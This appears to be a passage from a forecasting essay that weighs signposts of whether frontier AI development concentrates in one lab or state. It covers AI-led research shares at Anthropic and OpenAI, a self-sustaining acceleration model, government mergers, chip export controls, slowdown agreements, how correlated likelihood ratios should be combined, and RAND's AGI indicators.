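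Anthropic published such evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

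Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across labs.

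OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures suggest because research has many bottlenecks.

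According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, though agents rarely did high-level planning. Users at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day at public prices, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but this is some evidence against the assumption that AI researchers will be cheap to run.

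The figures for AI's share of work at OpenAI and Anthropic can't be compared, so they don't show that either lab is pulling away. Agents account for about 76% of the workdays at OpenAI (3.1 out of 4.1), while Claude leads 26% of the tasks at Anthropic. But an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's, and Anthropic counts only tasks that AI leads.

Even on a common scale, a high level of automation would be weak evidence about polarity. Suppose the chance that AI leads more than half of the research at some lab by the end of 2028 is 0.9 on a unipolar trajectory and 0.7 on a multipolar one, a ratio of only about 1.3. A large difference between labs would be much stronger evidence. The chance that one lab's AI leads most of its research while its nearest rival's leads less than a quarter might be 0.3 on a unipolar trajectory and 0.05 on a multipolar one, a ratio of 6.

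Someone would have to rate both labs the same way. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and have them monitor measures like these. If the same evaluators worked at two labs and rated both on Epoch's scale, they could publish the difference in ratings without revealing the research.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

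return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have grown about threefold a year, which makes the return about 1. ECI rises by about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The research gain per ECI point would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

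They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

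Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also think the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a recent gain above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every part of model development. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But research effort may now be growing faster. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return and raises the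 threshold. An estimated gain of 9% against a threshold of 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop isn't yet sustaining itself.

The labs could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Forecasts of an acceleration vary widely. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and neither is about how many labs would achieve them.

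Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to create power imbalances, because even a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in capability. They think the acceleration is more likely to start in tasks that computers can easily check, such as mathematics and software. A lab could then gain an enormous lead in programming without a similar lead in persuasion, manufacturing or military planning. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considered: progress stalls, gains continue with humans in charge, or AI improves itself without them. A lab could gain a large lead in the second future as well as the third.

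### Political routes to one pole

Governments could also create a single dominant project, with or without an acceleration, for example by merging the leading labs. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western countries centralised their AGI development. A single project could pool its members' computing power, which would speed up its work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down. The project would have closer ties to the US government and no commercial reason to sell its best systems.

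Forethought expects centralisation to concentrate power, partly because fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose abuses. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the overall effect very uncertain. It also disagrees that centralisation is inevitable.

A merger in one country might not produce a single pole worldwide. Forethought points out that China might respond by centralising its own projects and trying harder to steal the American project's models, which could result in two state projects of similar strength. A government could also let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, so that only development would be concentrated. Forethought considers this arrangement fragile, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than competitors can stop competing. A merger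 is therefore moderate evidence of a unipolar trajectory, and stronger evidence if China's labs are far behind when it happens.

The observable event is a change of ownership or command.

> Will any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta come under common control by 31 December 2028? Two companies come under common control if one acquires a majority of the other's voting rights, if the same company or government holds a majority of the voting rights in both, or if a government uses legal powers to direct the training of frontier models at both. Rules that cover only testing, security or the release of models do not count. A successor company takes its predecessor's place. The question resolves yes if a company filing, an official government document or reports by both Reuters and the Associated Press confirm the change by 31 January 2029, and no otherwise. Forecasts close on 31 December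 2026.

If a takeover happened in secret, the question would wrongly resolve "no". Forecasters will probably consider a takeover unlikely, which limits the question's value of information, but the question covers a possibility that benchmark scores can't detect in advance.

The second route is control of the chip supply. Akimitsu uses the economists' term "foreclosure" for shutting out competitors by denying them an essential input. A state with authority over the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines could shut out a rival country's labs this way. The resulting lead might take a year or more to appear in released models, since the rivals could keep using the chips they already had.

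Developers need chips before they can train models, so an export rule could be an early signpost. A forecaster could track whether a government bars a country with a frontier developer from buying advanced chips or renting them abroad, and whether the US share of AI computing power rises afterwards. Metaculus already hosts a question about that share. Export controls are only moderate evidence of a unipolar trajectory, because they may push the excluded country to build its own supply chain, which would help preserve a second pole.

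Agreements to slow down are the third route, and the direction of their effect is the least clear. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic wanted a verifiable global mechanism for slowing or pausing frontier development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that by mid-September Dario Amodei had called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

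A slowdown agreement could preserve a balance by giving followers time to catch up, or lock in the leader's advantage if it restricted everyone's training. An agreement that an agency could enforce against every state would create a singleton, however many labs stayed in business. The useful details are who signed, whether inspectors can verify compliance, and what happens to a party that breaks the terms. A voluntary statement with no inspections would be about equally likely on either trajectory.

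### Ranking the signposts

The table ranks readings by how much they should change a forecast, and then by how soon they might appear. "Strong" means a reading is at least five times as likely on one trajectory as on the other, "moderate" means two to five times, and "weak" means less than twice. "Early" means the reading could appear while rivals can still catch up. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has observed a completed unipolar trajectory.

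| Reading | Points towards | How early | Likelihood ratio | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research at one lab far more than at its rivals | Unipolar | Early | Strong | Poor, because labs use different measures |
| Only one developer matches the ECI record of a year earlier | Unipolar | Middle | Strong | Good for released models |
| A state cuts a rival off from advanced chips | Unipolar | Early | Moderate | Good, through published rules |
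| The leader holds back its best model for six months or more | Unipolar | Early | Moderate | Poor, because outsiders find out late |
| The gap in ECI points doubles while the lag in months stays the same | Unipolar | Early to middle | Moderate | Good, unless Epoch changes the scale |
| A government merges or takes command of leading labs | Unipolar within one country | Middle | Moderate | Good, unless it happens in secret |
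| Labs or states sign a slowdown agreement with inspections | Depends on the terms | Any time | Weak | Good |
| Three or more developers stay close together | Multipolar | Late | Weak | Good for released models |
| The open-weight lag stays under seven months | Multipolar | Late | Weak | Good for released models |
| Usage or revenue remains spread across many companies | Multipolar | Late | Weak | Partial |
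| AI's share of GDP rises | Neither | Late | About one | Partial |

The signposts that are easiest to measure are mostly weak. Developer counts and market shares are based on released products, so they change slowly. The most informative evidence comes from inside the labs. A practical set of questions would include the gap in ECI points and the number of developers that match last year's record, since both are available now, and add a comparison of AI-run research when evaluators can make one.

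Timing matters because a government or a rival needs time to act on the warning. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a signpost that appears after the leader can attack leaves no time to respond, however strong its likelihood ratio.

### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several observations is correct only if, on each trajectory, one observation doesn't make another more or less likely. Most of the indicators in the table don't meet this condition.

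Suppose the forecaster with a 33% prior sees four signs of a plural market: close scores, many developers, a short open-weight lag and widely spread usage. She gives each a likelihood ratio of 0.78. Multiplying all four gives 0.37 and lowers her forecast to about 15%. But if the last three follow almost automatically from close scores, she has counted nearly the same evidence four times, and her forecast should fall only to about 28%.

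The correct calculation uses the ratio of each new observation given the earlier ones:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

The same mistake can exaggerate evidence for a unipolar trajectory. Suppose one lab's lead widens to a year, which has a ratio of 8, and its price premium then doubles. If a doubled premium has a ratio of 3 on its own, multiplying the two gives 24 and a forecast of 92%. But a lab with a year's lead could probably raise its prices on either trajectory. If, given that lead, the probability of the premium doubling is 0.9 on a unipolar trajectory and 0.8 on a multipolar one, its ratio is only about 1.1. The combined ratio is then 9, and the forecast is about 82%.

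Cunningham and colleagues' model explains why capability, revenue and computing power tend to move together. A better AI model earns its developer more money, which buys more chips, which help to train a better model. Datasets on the three could therefore reflect a single process.

Questions can also be correlated because they share a source. Those about the longest lead, the number of developers and the open-weight lag all resolve from Epoch's table, so a single revision could change all three answers. Using a mix of sources reduces this correlation, but it doesn't make the underlying events independent.

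To avoid counting the same evidence twice, forecasters can group indicators that share a cause and count only the most informative reading from each group. Market indicators would form one group, evidence from inside the labs a second, and government actions a third. These groups still overlap, since a government might take over a lab that gains a sudden lead. Forecasters could estimate the overlap with Metaculus's conditional pairs, for example by forecasting the chance of a merger if one lab has a year-long lead and if none does.

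### RAND's indicators

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, gives another list of indicators, covering five subjects: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and capabilities that matter for national security. None of the five is about the number of developers or the size of a lead.

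Sarma and colleagues chose the RAND indicators to track when AGI might arrive and which side of several disputes the evidence supports, such as whether larger training runs will keep producing better models. An indicator can be very useful for those purposes and still have a likelihood ratio close to one for polarity. For example, they rate trends in computing power as one of the most robust signals of the timeline, but the world's total computing power could grow just as fast with one dominant lab as with six.

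Most of RAND's subjects could be adapted by comparing the first and second actors instead of measuring the overall level.

| Subject | What RAND suggests monitoring | Version for polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Scores on tests that memorisation can't solve | Gap between the best two developers on an open-ended scale |
| AI research | Share of research tasks that AI has largely automated | Difference in that share between labs, on a common method |
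| Economic usefulness | Productivity and depth of adoption | Largest supplier's share of AI profits |
| Computing power | Cost of training runs and the gains from larger ones | Each developer's or country's share of the total |
| Security capabilities | Performance on tests relevant to national security | Time until a second country's models can do the same |

The two approaches agree most closely on AI research. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and recommend that labs develop standardised ways of monitoring it. They acknowledge that a lab might refuse to go first because its figures could help competitors or attract regulators. They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions about longer timelines if AI automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's 26% isn't directly comparable with that threshold, because RAND doesn't define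 automation by Epoch's levels.

RAND warns against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. The same caution applies to signposts of polarity. Forecasters can use a likelihood ratio to decide how far to move a probability, but choosing a response also requires weighing the harms of acting too early or too late.

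GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the RAND report under the direction of human researchers, who then checked and revised the text. The report warns that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Language models trained on much of the same writing could add to this problem, so agreement between RAND's list and other lists shouldn't count as fully independent support. The list leaves out polarity because RAND was asking about the arrival of AGI, not about who would control it.
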